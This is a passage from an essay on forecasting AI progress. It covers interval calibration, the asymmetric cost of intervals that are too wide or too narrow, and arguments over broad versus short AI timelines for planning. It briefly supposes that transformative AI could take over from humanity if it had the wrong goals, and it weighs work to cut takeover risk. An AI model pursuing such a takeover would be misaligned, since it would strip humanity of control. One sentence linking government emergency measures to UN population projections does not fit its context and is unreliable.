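Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most were too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months happened in six to 18 months. Todd's own figures from March 2025, presented as a continuation of the trend to the end of 2026, were also too low.

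When misses all fall on the same side, widening the interval is an odd response because it adds as much probability to slow progress, which hasn't been the problem, as to fast progress. For a forecast that still uses the 2019–2025 trend, it is correct to move the centre instead.

Most current forecasts don't use this correction. The estimate of 3.6 months comes from the faster period, so it already corrects for the miss. Dividing it by the old error ratio of 1.94 would give a doubling time of 1.9 months, and five doublings in just over nine months. This assumes a second break in the trend, in the same direction and of the same size as the 2025 surprise, which needs its own evidence. Feedback from AI research could provide that evidence, but a forecaster whose model already includes the feedback should not also add a shift for it.

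Progress has also sometimes been slower than projected. Compute growth fell short of its trend after 2018 and again after 2023. In Naam's comparison with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times too long. The long-run energy and technology records don't support a general rule to expect faster progress either.

When the causes of error differ on each side, a lopsided interval is better than shifting the interval or widening it equally on both sides. The compute forecast above is already lopsided, with a ceiling on the high side and a long tail on the low side. For time horizons, one could use the factor of 4.1 on the early side, because of feedback, and 2.0 on the late side, which would give 8.5 to 26 months. This isn't clearly an improvement, since developers may be close to exhausting the easy gains from reinforcement learning,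 which would justify the larger factor on the late side too.

### What an interval that is too wide costs

It is tempting to widen generously and call it caution. One way to compare the costs is to ask how much probability a forecast gives, on average, to what actually happens. Suppose the errors are normal and the stated standard deviation is $r$ times the true one. The average logarithm of the loss, compared with a perfectly calibrated forecast, is

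$$\ln r+\frac{1}{2r^2}-\frac12$$

| Stated interval | Probability given to the outcome, compared with a calibrated forecast |
|---|---|
| 4.1 times too narrow | 660 times lower |
| 2 times too narrow | 2.2 times lower |
| 2 times too wide | 1.4 times lower |
| 4.1 times too wide | 2.6 times lower |

Being too narrow hurts a forecast far more than being too wide, which is a good reason to widen when in doubt. But a forecast that is 4.1 times too wide does slightly worse by this measure than one half as wide as it should be.

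The loss also affects decisions. Widening adds probability to very early dates as well as very late ones, though people who widen out of humility often think only of the late ones. In the time-horizon example, the stated interval gives essentially no chance of five doublings within nine months. The physics curve gives less than 0.2%, and the curve with $u=3$ gives about 3%. The $u=3$ curve also gives about 0.6% to six months, which would require the horizon to double every five weeks. A government might pay for emergency measures on the basis of these figures, because of a number that came from the UN's projections of national populations. Someone who dislikes the forecast could as easily make the opposite mistake by pointing to the 3% that the same curve gives to a wait of more than three years.

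A wide interval can also make new evidence look unimportant. Five doublings at the old pace of seven months would take 35 months, which is inside the interval of 8.5 to 38 months. Someone who adopted that interval could treat the old and new trends as equally consistent with it, and so dismiss the finding that the trend roughly doubled in speed, one of the most consequential in the field. The central estimate still matters, so it should always appear next to the interval.

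### Planning across a wide range of dates

Because the intervals are wide, Ord thinks most people who argue over whether AI timelines are short or long should instead have broad timelines. A broad timeline is a probability distribution that gives substantial weight to dates from the next few years to several decades away. The milestone being forecast is transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

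The argument for a wide range is that well-informed people disagree a great deal, and a narrow range requires thinking that one's peers have almost no chance of understanding the question better. Those peers also have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, gave 28% to the current presidential term, 35% to the next one, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. In 2023, his distribution overlapped heavily with those of Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil despite very different medians, and Ord suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable choice.

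Pooling forecasts produces a wide distribution without a widening factor, and it puts the extra probability where some informed person expects the event. But it assumes that the forecasters have all seen the same evidence, and many published forecasts predate the mathematical results and the acceleration estimates of autumn 2026. Averaging in a forecast that the forecaster would now revise adds outdated opinion rather than uncertainty.

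Ord warns planners against picking whichever date they like because the evidence doesn't exclude it. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't is making this mistake. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until the event is close. Governments should hedge more against early arrival, but people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the later dates. By 2035, the leading companies and the party in power could be different, and China's chip industry could be strong enough to change the race, so plans fitted closely to today's conditions would do badly.

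Slow projects also keep more of their value than people assume. A book takes about five years to have its effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. An organisation or research field takes as long to found and can grow for decades. Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have its effect should stick with it about half the time.

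These results depend on the distribution. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. If they are right, and if that event would make the book pointless, the book keeps at most 35% to 65% of its expected value. The chance that this happens in later years would lower that further.

The main reply is that the distribution is wide, but people should still act mostly on its early part, even if the later part is more probable. On this view, if AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared, so each person's work matters more. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and a fast transition is probably more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes later, while a project that needs ten years is worth little if AI comes in three.

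Suppose that, compared with transformative AI arriving in the next presidential term, work counts three times as much if it arrives in the current term and a third as much if it arrives after the next. With Kokotajlo's figures, the current term then deserves 64% of the effort, although the probability of arrival in that term is 28%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes the multiplier. More time would bring more people and money to the problem and a better understanding of it. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2 to 6. This could offset only part of a threefold advantage for early scenarios, because governments and others would also be spending more by then and the best opportunities would be taken.

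The note estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future is worth 30% to 50% more when AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 rather than by the end of 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one. Researchers and officials who can start immediately may well manage the larger cut in the earlier case, but donors probably can't, since money is hard to spend well in a hurry. Forethought finds that work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, has the most leverage in timelines of more than ten years.

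Both sides are arguing about how much each scenario matters, and a forecast should leave that out. A planner who gives the current term a 28% probability and puts 64% of the effort there should still publish 28%. If the planner published 64%, readers who agreed about the leverage would apply the same weight again and end up with about 90%.
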